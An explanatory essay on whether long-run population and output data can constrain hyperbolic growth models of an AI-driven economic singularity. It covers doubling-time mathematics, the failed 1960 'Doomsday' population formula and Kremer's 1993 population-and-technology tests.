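# Do long-run growth data constrain models of an AI-driven growth singularity?

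## How growth can accelerate to a singularity, and what it means for data to constrain it

Economic growth is the rise over time in the value of the goods and services that people produce. Economists measure it for the whole world with gross world product, or world output, which is the value of everything produced in a year, adjusted for inflation. Growth in the richest countries has been remarkably steady for two centuries. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), by David Roodman of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Over thousands of years, however, world growth has accelerated. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took millennia.

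Several researchers have described this acceleration with a single equation that, carried forward, gives infinite output at a finite date. Mathematically, that date is a singularity. Singularities also appear in some economic models in which artificial intelligence (AI) can do the work of people. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, point out that physics rules it out, but they take seriously the possibility that growth could resemble the equation for a time, until land, energy or something else limits it. Researchers disagree about how fast growth could become before then, and about whether long records of population and output help to answer that question.

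### Exponential, doubly exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. Superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate rises, includes doubly exponential and hyperbolic growth. In doubly exponential growth, the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially, so the growth rate rises in proportion to that logarithm. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to a power of the quantity, and that power is the feedback exponent, B.

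In the table, the first doubling takes 20 years for each kind of growth. The doubly exponential case starts at a level of 2, in arbitrary units.

| Years taken by the | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | no limit |
| Doubly exponential | 20 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 6.4 | 2.8 | no limit |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 20 | 13.7 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 63 |
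| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 40 |

With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... = 40 years. With B = 0.55, each takes about 68 percent as long as the last, and the total is 63 years. Under doubly exponential growth, doublings also keep getting shorter, but so slowly that their total time grows without limit. The first thousand take about 199 years. The doubly exponential path is ahead of the hyperbolic path with B = 0.55 for the first three doublings, but only the hyperbolic path ends in a singularity.

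Let f(y) be the absolute amount by which a quantity y increases per year. Each small gain dy takes dy/f(y) years, so the time y takes to reach infinity is the sum of these times, the integral of 1/f(y). If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. It is finite when f(y) is y to any power above 1, and infinite when f(y) is y times log y. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets out this condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that improve AI, and warns against reading a singularity into every rising growth rate. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after is superexponential, but if the rate keeps rising by equal steps, the level stays finite at every date.

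### The hyperbolic equation and the time left

The hyperbolic equation is

growth rate of y = s × y^B,

where y is population or output and s is a constant that sets the pace. If B = 0 the growth rate is s whatever the level, which is exponential growth. If B is negative, growth slows as y rises. If B is positive, a larger y grows faster.

To solve it, write the growth rate as (dy/dt)/y, so that dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). Dividing both sides by y^(1+B) and integrating from today, when y = y₀ and t = 0, gives

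y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt.

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero when t = y₀^(−B)/(sB). Since y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite, this is the singularity. The constants s and y₀ drop out once today's growth rate, g = s × y₀^B, takes their place:

years to the singularity = 1/(B × g).

At 3 percent growth and B = 1, the time left before the divergence is 1/(1 × 0.03), or about 33 years. It is about 61 years with B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for world output since 10,000 BCE. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports that doubling the world economy has multiplied its absolute growth by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which implies a B between 0.5 and 0.75. It puts the divergence about 200 years away for an economy growing at 1 percent. The rule gives 200 years for B = 0.5 and 133 for B = 0.75.

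The rule also shows why the equation can matter even though the infinity is impossible. A common threshold for "explosive" growth is 30 percent a year. On a hyperbolic path with B = 1, growth rises from 3 to 30 percent in 30 years. Output is then ten times its present level, and the singularity is still more than three years away. With B = 0.55, the same rise takes about 55 years and output increases roughly 66-fold. The equation therefore has to hold only over a large but finite range to produce explosive growth. Explosive growth is also possible without a singularity, since an economy could in principle settle at a steady 35 percent.

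The rule calculates the singularity's date from the growth rate observed now. A curve fitted to old data implies its own growth rate at today's level of output. If the economy is growing more slowly than that, the curve's singularity comes sooner than the rule's, so two forecasters with the same B can disagree by decades.

When B = 1, the straight line in the solution is the reciprocal of the level, so hyperbolic growth is easy to check by eye. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plots one divided by world population against time, where hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line falling to zero. Beyond the point where the line crosses zero, the formula has no meaning because it gives a negative population.

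Some writers use "hyperbolic" only for B = 1, where the growth rate is directly proportional to the level. Others use it for every B greater than 0, as the definition above does. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argued that the important question is whether B exceeds 0. An estimate of 0.55 counts against direct proportionality but still implies growth with a singularity.

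### What produces the feedback

B compresses a whole economy into one number. To explain where it comes from, economists use a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of its inputs. In a bakery, labour is the baker's working hours, capital is the oven, and technology is the recipe. A common version, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

with Y for output, A for technology, K for capital, L for labour and α for a fraction between 0 and 1. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, as a second identical bakery would. Technology is unlike the others because using an idea does not use it up: both bakeries can follow the same recipe. Double the technology as well, and output quadruples.

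The next ingredient is reinvestment. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calls an input accumulable if putting output back into it raises its stock. Ovens are accumulable, but land mostly is not. Labour was accumulable in poor farming societies, where more food meant more surviving children and so more workers. The demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as countries grow richer, broke that link. AI able to do people's jobs would restore it in another form, since firms could then buy more labour with their profits.

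In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his technical paper, Roodman (2020) gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each stock. The ordinary inputs have doubled and so has technology, so output is 2 × 2 = 4. In the next generation, four units go into each stock, which triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Another round would take each stock from 6 to 42 and output to 1,764. If technology instead stayed at one unit, output would go 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth. Growth accelerates only because the economy can reinvest in technology as well as in everything else.

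The same example shows where a value of B comes from. If each stock is x, output is x². With continuous reinvestment, x increases at the rate x², so its proportional growth rate is x. Output's proportional growth rate is then 2x, or twice the square root of output, which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 0.5.

The singularity depends partly on treating time as continuous. In the version that moves one generation at a time, output becomes enormous but is finite after any number of generations. Roodman makes this point about real innovations, which take time to spread. Ord proves that if each trip around the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit before any date, so no singularity can occur however much each trip adds. Growth can still be superexponential, so a lag rules out infinite output but doesn't determine how large output gets.

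Standard growth theory avoids the acceleration in a different way. In the model Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the model does not explain, so the economy settles into steady growth. Roodman found that when every input in a model of this type responds to output, steady positive growth essentially never occurs, and the inputs either explode or decay instead. This makes acceleration theoretically unsurprising. But the result applies to equations with fixed rates of reinvestment, and whether they describe a real economy depends on how its inputs behave.

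Technology is the input whose behaviour matters most, and the usual description comes from the economist Charles Jones. In his 1995 model technology grows at a rate proportional to

A^(φ−1) × R^λ,

where R is the number of researchers and λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. The returns parameter φ (phi) captures how existing technology affects the making of new technology. A microscope that helps biologists find the next result pushes φ up. If the easy discoveries came first and only hard ones remain, φ is low.

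Suppose the number of researchers is constant. If φ = 1, technology grows exponentially. If φ is below 1, its growth rate falls toward zero, and if φ is above 1, there is a singularity. Trammell and Korinek give the example of φ = 2, where the growth rate is proportional to the level of technology. If the first doubling takes one period, the next takes half a period, then a quarter, and the singularity arrives at the end of the second period. They infer that φ has been below 1, because the number of researchers has grown for a long time while productivity growth has not sped up. In the most extensive study they cite, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at −2.1.

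A φ that low looks fatal to any singularity, but it is so only while research effort stays roughly constant. If the resources going into research themselves grow with technology, say as A^p, the exponent on technology becomes φ − 1 + λp. With φ = −2.1 and λ = 1 it is positive once p exceeds 3.1. So the question shifts from how hard ideas are to find to how strongly better technology enlarges the effort to find them. (Readers of the original papers should watch the notation. Erdil and Besiroglu's φ equals 1 minus Jones's, so a high value there means that ideas get harder to find quickly, and Roodman's equals Jones's minus 1.)

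The last tool is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because extra left shoes are useless. If labour is fixed, adding machines can raise output without limit only when the elasticity is at least 1. Suppose an economy with equal weights on machines and labour gets a thousand times as many machines and no more labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, output does not quite double, and no further number of machines will double it. With an elasticity of 2, it rises about 266-fold.

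In the later version of their review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today at no more than 1. Capital accumulates as output grows but labour does not, so labour limits output. The same reasoning applies to tasks within a job or an industry. Jones and Tonetti model automation with an elasticity of substitution between tasks well below 1, and find that the tasks left to people limit output even after machines have taken over most tasks.

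### The historical series

Most of the statistical work relies on four sets of estimates. In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey published a coarse series of human population going back to 1 million BCE, for which he posited 125,000 people. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published population figures from 10,000 BCE onward in a 1978 atlas of population history. Angus Maddison estimated world output for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and at closer intervals after that. In 1998 the economist Brad De Long extended Maddison's output estimates back to 1 million BCE by inferring income per person from population growth.

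For the distant past, an output series is mostly a population series. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. This is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, Maddison's value for bare subsistence.

### Three senses of "constrain"

Saying that long-run growth data constrain a growth model can mean that they determine a parameter precisely, rule out a competing model, or narrow a forecast. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

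Estimating a parameter means assuming the equation is right and finding which values fit the data. Roodman's B of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.05, so values between about 0.45 and 0.65 are compatible with his series. That range is fairly tight, but it depends on the equation and on the ancient figures, which Garfinkel disputes.

Data can favor one growth model over another only where the two predict different outcomes. Roodman's statistical test rejects exponential growth, which is easy to do over ten millennia, but this does not establish hyperbolic growth, because other kinds of growth also accelerate. In a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, more people produce more technology, and technology supports more people. Its solutions are double exponentials, which accelerate but never reach a singularity. Michael Kremer reworked the model in 1993 with a different functional form that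 does produce a singularity, though the economic story is nearly the same. A test against exponential growth cannot choose between the two models, and double-exponential and hyperbolic paths can stay close together for several doublings, as the table of doubling times shows.

Narrowing a forecast is the sense of "constrain" that matters for AI, and the hardest for data to meet. If the hyperbolic equation holds, then at 3 percent growth a B between 0.45 and 0.65 puts the singularity between 51 and 74 years away. This range covers only the uncertainty about B and leaves out the possibility that the equation stops applying. Ord shows that whether a process reaches a singularity depends on how growth responds at every level up to infinity, so measurements at the levels reached so far neither confirm nor exclude one unless the forecaster assumes a functional form.

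Forecasts from past growth have some value. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* evaluates forecast intervals meant to contain the outcome 68 percent of the time, at horizons of up to 50 years. For growth in output per person, the intervals from several simple models contained the outcome close to 68 percent of the time in the median country, though results varied considerably between countries. But the intervals widen quickly as the horizon lengthens. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, pooled more than a century of data from 113 countries and still found very wide uncertainty about growth paths over the next hundred years. Both studies cover the modern period, in which growth has mostly been steady and later decades resembled earlier ones.

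Forecasting a singularity requires assuming that kind of continuity over a much longer span. If the ancient acceleration happened because higher output increased population and larger populations improved technology, there is reason to doubt that assumption, because the link between output and population growth has since weakened. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Roodman, whose fitted model makes a singularity all but certain, allows that "history need not repeat itself". AI Impacts finds it unclear how much weight the long trend deserves against the slowdown of recent decades. Erdil and Besiroglu, who consider explosive growth from AI about as likely as not by the end of the century, caution that predicting it means extending economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

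Anyone who applies a value of B estimated from ancient data to an economy run largely by AI therefore also has to argue that reinvestment once again enlarges every input that matters, and that research responds to those inputs about as it did when they were people. The evidence on both claims comes from modern birth rates, research productivity and how easily machines replace workers, and population estimates for 5000 BCE have no bearing on either.

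## The 1960 population formula whose singularity fell in November 2026

In November 1960, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published a formula for world population that went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The formula describes population, whereas most later work describes output, but it uses the same hyperbolic equation. Population data from the years since 1960 can therefore be used to test that equation, because they were not available when the formula was published.

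### An argument from cooperation

Biologists usually assumed that population growth slows with crowding. In the logistic model, animals compete for food and space, so the growth rate falls as numbers rise and the population levels off. The model fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) argued that the model applies to creatures that cannot communicate. People can communicate, so they form coalitions, and a large enough coalition resembles a single player in a game against nature. An extra member may then make everyone safer and better supplied.

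They expressed this as a growth rate that rises with the population N:

growth rate of N = a × N^(1/k),

which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1/k. Its solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t is the date, t₀ is the singularity, and K and k are constants to estimate. Coalitions appear nowhere in the formula, and any process that makes growth rise with population in this way, such as the technological feedback in Kremer's model, would produce the same curve.

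To estimate the constants, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 population estimates from reference works, covering the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped figures that seemed to copy one another. They left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. Least squares, a method that minimises the squared gaps between curve and data, gave

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.990.

The stated errors were 5.50 years on the date, 14 billion on the numerator and 0.009 on the exponent. The root mean square gap between the formula and the data was about 7 percent. An exponent of 0.990 gives B = 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population.

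### A joke with a serious point

The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, says the exact day was a joke and points out that a margin of error of five and a half years makes it meaningless. Many readers missed the joke. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes a sensation in newspapers and magazines around the world, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as the latest person to predict human extinction, with "earnest and scholarly equations".

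The serious part of the paper concerned birth control. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people would run out of room before food, contrary to what pessimists of the time expected. Technology had kept food supply in step with population for a hundred generations, they wrote, and would probably do so for three more. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady by matching births to deaths. In 1960 that would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

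*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961, including one from the demographer Ansley Coale. A further reply to critics in 1962 distinguished projections from forecasts. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the full exchange. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) summarises the early objections: the prediction was outlandish, the formula was suspiciously simple, and no model supported it. The lack of a model matters most for a forecast. A single growth rate combines births and deaths, and projecting the two separately shows that growth caused by falling death rates must eventually run out, because death rates cannot fall below zero.

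### The formula against the record

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations figures, in billions of people at mid-year. The UN figure for 2026 is a projection. The last column shows a simpler forecast, which starts from the formula's 1960 population and keeps its 1960 growth rate of 1.5 percent constant.

| Year | Formula | Recorded | Formula's error | Constant growth from 1960 |
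|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% | 2.8 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −11% | 3.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | −4% | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | +14% | 5.1 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 58 times too high | 7.5 |

For about forty years the hyperbola forecast population better than constant growth did. Articles in *Science* checked it in 1975 and 1987, the second titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In 1994, the halfway point, the population was still ahead of the formula, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* After that, the formula's values rose above the actual population. By 2026 the constant-growth forecast was about 9 percent too low, while the hyperbola was approaching infinity. Even if the singularity is moved five and a half years later, to allow for the stated error in the date, and the other constants are left unchanged, the formula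 gives 31 billion people for mid-2026.

The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining until the singularity, so by 1980 it required faster growth than the 1968 peak of 2.1 percent a year, which world population growth has never regained. Anyone comparing growth rates could have seen the divergence by about 1980. The population itself took some fifteen years longer to fall below the formula's curve because it had started the period above it.

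The demographic transition explains why the population first ran ahead of the formula and later fell behind it. Gibbs notes that medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates quickly in many countries while birth rates stayed high, which produced the early lead. Birth rates then fell too, and the global rate is now roughly half its 1960 level (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The 1960 paper had called for a cut of about that size, but the decline came mostly from families choosing to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for.

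Biological limits would eventually have stopped population from growing as the formula predicted. By 2017 the formula required growth of 10 percent a year, and even the countries with the highest birth rates have had only about five or six births a year for every hundred people. But growth stopped following the formula at about 2 percent a year, far below the biological limit. That limit would therefore have given a poor estimate of when the acceleration would end.

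### The reassessments of 2025 and 2026

As the date approached, the economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the 1960 paper in *Science* under the title "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, agrees that the formula worked at first and eventually failed, but objects that Birchenall overlooks the 1960 paper's irony. Rocha had discussed that paper with von Foerster, who wanted to show that a stationary model was hopeless and to urge people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to. On this reading, the larger lesson is that extrapolation fails in systems that regulate themselves.

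The 1960 text supports Rocha only in part. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and its last pages contain an appeal to readers to prevent that. But it also states, with no sign of irony, that "we can predict doomsday within approximately ten years", and it describes the peoplo-stat as something people would have to build, with extraordinary difficulty, whereas Rocha describes regulation that emerges by itself. Whatever von Foerster intended, later forecasters need to know how long growth could be expected to continue in the same way, which the fit to past data did not show.

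Two physics papers from 2025 refit the population record. Victor Yakovenko, in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700 to 2000, which extrapolates to a singularity in 2030. Growth before then was much slower. On a plot of one divided by population, the downward slope becomes about four times as steep around 1693, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues date the hyperbolic period from about 1680 to 1966, with a singularity in 2026. Before 1680 they find long stretches of constant percentage growth, and more than five centuries in antiquity with the population near 200 million. The 1960 formula gives only about 95 million for the start of that era, so its close fit over two millennia depended partly on the estimates then available.

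The two papers agree that population no longer follows the hyperbola. Their replacement curves both fit recent decades well but differ sharply about the future. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, after which the population falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's peak already looks too low, because the World Bank series behind the fit stood at 8.062 billion in 2023, and growth of only 0.7 percent a year would have taken it to 8.23 billion by 2026. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues instead fit the years since 1966 with a curve proportional to (t − 1919)^1.1, which has no peak. An exponent so close to 1 means that the population has grown by nearly the same number of people each year.

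Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues also propose the population curve as a model for the growth of AI, and conclude that general constraints will prevent a singularity there too. They do not show that the two processes share a mechanism. Hyperbolic population growth ended because births fell, a constraint with no obvious counterpart in the production of computers.

### Later curve fitters

Other researchers kept fitting hyperbolas after the record had begun to depart from them. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette used population data up to 2000 in a 2001 paper that also examined economic and financial indices. Yakovenko reports that they tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and obtained exponents k of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three versions fit the data reasonably well, because a larger exponent can offset a later date. The 1960 paper's error of 0.009 on its exponent therefore looks far too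 small. *Hominid evolution* (2010) puts the singularity at about 2040 and matches the pre-2000 record well. When new data fall below the old curve, a forecaster can preserve the fit by moving the singularity to a later date.

Andrey Korotayev's work extends the approach to output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a simple hyperbola to population and a "quadratic" one, proportional to 1/(t₀ − t)², to Maddison's estimates of world output from year 1 to 1973. Under the quadratic curve, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of output, so B = 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Maddison's early output figures are few and based largely on population. The period also ends in 1973, just after population growth peaked, and the paper acknowledges that population has since left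 the hyperbola.

In papers from the 2010s, Ron Nielsen plotted the reciprocals of historical population and output estimates, found nearly straight lines, and argued that they ruled out a takeoff during the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko used the same kind of plot with a different population series and found a sharp bend around 1700. Whether a takeoff appears seems to depend on the data set and on how much curvature the analyst tolerates.

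A close fit is weak evidence in all these cases because any smooth, steeply rising curve with two or three adjustable constants will pass near most points of a similarly shaped series. Neighbouring estimates also depend on each other, because historians fill gaps by interpolation and Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues constructed their 206 data points by repeatedly smoothing figures from several sources. Standard errors that allow for this dependence would show how many other curves fit about as well. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues warn that data far from a singularity give unreliable estimates of its date even when the fit looks accurate. A forecast test is harder to pass because the analyst cannot adjust the constants after seeing the outcome.

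### How far the 1960 forecast reached

Von Foerster and colleagues' forecast covered a wider range of population than all the evidence behind it, at growth rates the world had never experienced. Their curve goes through about five doublings between year 0 and 1960, and more than seven between 1960 and the middle of 2026. They thought the extrapolation modest and wrote that it went only 4 percent beyond the last observation, but years are a misleading measure of distance on a hyperbola. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

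The stated errors, like the standard error on Roodman's B, were calculated on the assumption that the equation was correct. They therefore did not reflect the risk that it would stop holding, which it did within a decade of publication.

The formula was nevertheless tested against population, and only one part of the feedback behind it failed. Technology kept up with the number of people, as the 1960 paper had predicted, and the world feeds more than 8 billion. The link that failed was from greater resources to more births. Growth would not need that link if machines did people's work, so the formula's failure does not rule out accelerating output. But two thousand years of population estimates did not show which link would fail first, or when.

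## Kremer's 1993 test of whether larger populations grow faster

Von Foerster and colleagues had no economic theory of why a larger population should grow faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one by combining two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had held that the available technology limits how many people can live, and the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that more people means more potential inventors. Together, these ideas imply that a population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Kremer tested this prediction on a million years of population estimates, and separately on regions that had lost contact with each other.

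### From more people to faster growth

The model uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, with the population P as labour and a fixed amount of land T in place of capital:

Y = A × P^(1−c) × T^c.

The exponent c, between 0 and 1, is land's share. The larger it is, the more a shortage of land limits output. Setting T to 1 and dividing by P gives income per person, A/P^c, which rises as technology improves and falls as population grows.

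Malthus's idea enters as a subsistence income, ȳ. Above it the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. In the simple version of the model this adjustment is instantaneous, so income always equals ȳ. Then A/P^c = ȳ, which rearranges to

P = (A/ȳ)^(1/c).

Technology alone now determines the population, which grows 1/c times as fast as technology. With c = 1/3, doubling technology multiplies the population by eight.

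The last assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. Since one idea can serve everyone, technology grows at the rate g × P, where g is research productivity per person. Multiplying by 1/c gives

growth rate of P = (g/c) × P,

which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1.

In Kremer's model, the population that matters is everyone whose ideas can eventually spread to a place. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from at least as many inventors. The model therefore does not predict that populous countries outgrow small ones. Unlike Ronald Lee's 1988 model, it also does not depend on hardship spurring invention. If crowding forced people to invent, invention should have slowed as incomes rose, but it sped up.

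Population cannot keep adjusting instantly, because technology grows ever faster while there is a limit to how fast people can have children. In the fuller version of the model, technology eventually grows too fast for population to keep up, and income rises above subsistence. Kremer assumes, based on studies of fertility, that population growth increases with income in poor societies and decreases with it in rich ones. Population growth then peaks and declines, so the full model has no population singularity and includes the demographic transition that the 1960 formula missed. It does not give a date for the transition.

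### A million years of population figures

Kremer's series divides the time from 1 million BCE to 1990 into 37 periods. It uses Deevey's figures before 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones's from then until 1900, and mostly United Nations figures after that. The numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book, according to Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* For each period, Kremer compared the average population growth rate with the population at the start. If technology had advanced independently of population, the two would be unrelated.

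Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year, with a standard error of 0.03, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin. Population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, because random shocks average out over them, the slope was 0.50.

A straight line assumes that B is 1. Kremer also let B vary, with these results:

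| Last period begins | Longer periods weighted more | B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | yes | 1.03 | 0.081 |
| 1960 | yes | 1.22 | 0.112 |
| 1980 | no | 1.43 | 0.122 |
| 1960 | no | 0.907 | 0.0965 |

The paper appears to have swapped the two unweighted estimates. Leaving out the decades after 1970, when growth slowed, should raise B, as it does in the weighted rows. The constants listed with 1.43 also imply growth of about 3.8 percent a year in the 1980s, twice the rate in Kremer's data. The estimates range from 0.9 to 1.4 in either order, and Kremer advises taking them "with a grain of salt" because a wide range of values fits nearly as well. Roodman adds that the method handles random shocks inconsistently, which makes the standard errors unreliable too.

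All four values are well above zero, but the ancient figures contribute less to that result than the length of the series suggests. Deevey estimates that 86.5 million people were alive in 4000 BCE, while McEvedy and Jones estimate 7 million. Kremer's regression on Deevey's series alone still gives a slope of 0.52, the same as the main series. A twelvefold disagreement can leave the slope unchanged because the regression measures errors in percentage points of growth. In 1000 BCE, with 50 million people, a slope of 0.52 implies growth of 0.03 percent a year, while the main series has 0.14 percent. The prediction is too low by a factor of five, but the error is only a tenth of a percentage point, which is small compared with the 2 percent growth of the 1960s.

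A more demanding check uses the reciprocal of population, which should fall in a straight line over time if B = 1. The slope over any period gives the extra growth per billion people. Kremer's figures imply 2.4 percentage points per billion from 10,000 BCE to year 1, 0.25 from year 1 to 1600, and 0.42 from 1600 to 1960. In the simple model, these three numbers would be equal. Growth did accelerate over the whole span, but the line that fits so well mainly describes the last few centuries.

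Kremer anticipated the objection that the pattern dates only from the Industrial Revolution. Average population growth was below 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037 percent from then to year 1, and 0.073 percent from year 1 to 1600. If the ancient estimates are roughly right, these averages show that growth accelerated before industrialization, but three averages cannot establish that the growth rate was proportional to population. In the weighted regressions, the link between population and growth is statistically significant for every end date after 4000 BCE. Without the weights, it is not significant for end dates during the decline of Rome, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, or the early seventeenth century.

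### Regions separated by rising seas

Kremer's other test compares separate regions, so it does not depend on the timing of world growth. At the end of the Ice Age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If the separated regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people. They should then have developed technology faster and become more densely populated. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage restored contact between the Old World and the Americas. The last column gives the densities the simple model predicts when its pace is set to match the Old World.

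| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars. Mainland Australia, populated by hunters and gatherers, ranked third. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

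Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance of this order is 1 in 24 if technology is unrelated to size. Adding Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120. Those odds assume every order is equally likely, but the regions differed in more than size. The Old World had most of the large animals that people have domesticated, and more than half of mainland Australia is desert. A single such advantage for the largest region would make the observed order much less surprising. Tasmania and Flinders Island mostly support a narrower claim, that very small groups struggle to keep their technology. Britain and Japan also lagged after losing their land links, but they are weaker cases because immigrants later brought them farming and metalworking.

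The quantitative version fits the populations of Australia and Tasmania but underestimates that of the Americas by a factor of six. The Old World is a more serious problem, because to reach 407 million people by 1500, the model needs 3.35 percentage points of extra growth per billion people, more than six times the slope from the world series. Old World population would then have been growing at 1.4 percent a year in 1500, compared with 0.25 percent in Kremer's world series, and would have reached a singularity in the 1570s. Kremer acknowledges that the required pace is too high and suggests that the population figure for 10,000 BCE may be too low. Starting from 10 million people and treating the world as one region lowers the required slope to 0.85 points per billion.

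Even a perfect ranking would provide little evidence about a singularity. If more people produce more ideas, the larger of two regions that start out otherwise alike stays ahead whether growth in both is speeding up or slowing down. The regional evidence therefore supports the link from people to ideas but does not determine the value of B.

### How B depends on the difficulty of new ideas

The simple model assumes that technology grows in proportion to the number of people, however advanced it already is. Jones's research equation relaxes this. If everyone contributes to research, technology grows at the rate

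g × P^λ × A^(φ−1),

where λ allows for duplicated or shared effort and φ is the returns parameter. At subsistence income A = ȳ × P^c, so A^(φ−1) is proportional to P^(−(1−φ)c). Population growth is 1/c times technology growth, and therefore

B = λ − (1 − φ) × c.

When research is proportional to population, λ = 1 and the exponent B is 1 − (1 − φ) × c. If φ = 1, B is 1, which is Kremer's original value. If each inventor adds a fixed absolute amount to technology, φ = 0, and B is 2/3 when c = 1/3.

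Land's share, c, determines how much technology has to advance to support a larger population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1800, the population in Kremer's series rose 225-fold. In the model, this requires a sixfold improvement in technology if c = 1/3, but less than a doubling if c = 0.1. With a smaller land share, the world has used up fewer of the easy ideas by the time it reaches the same population.

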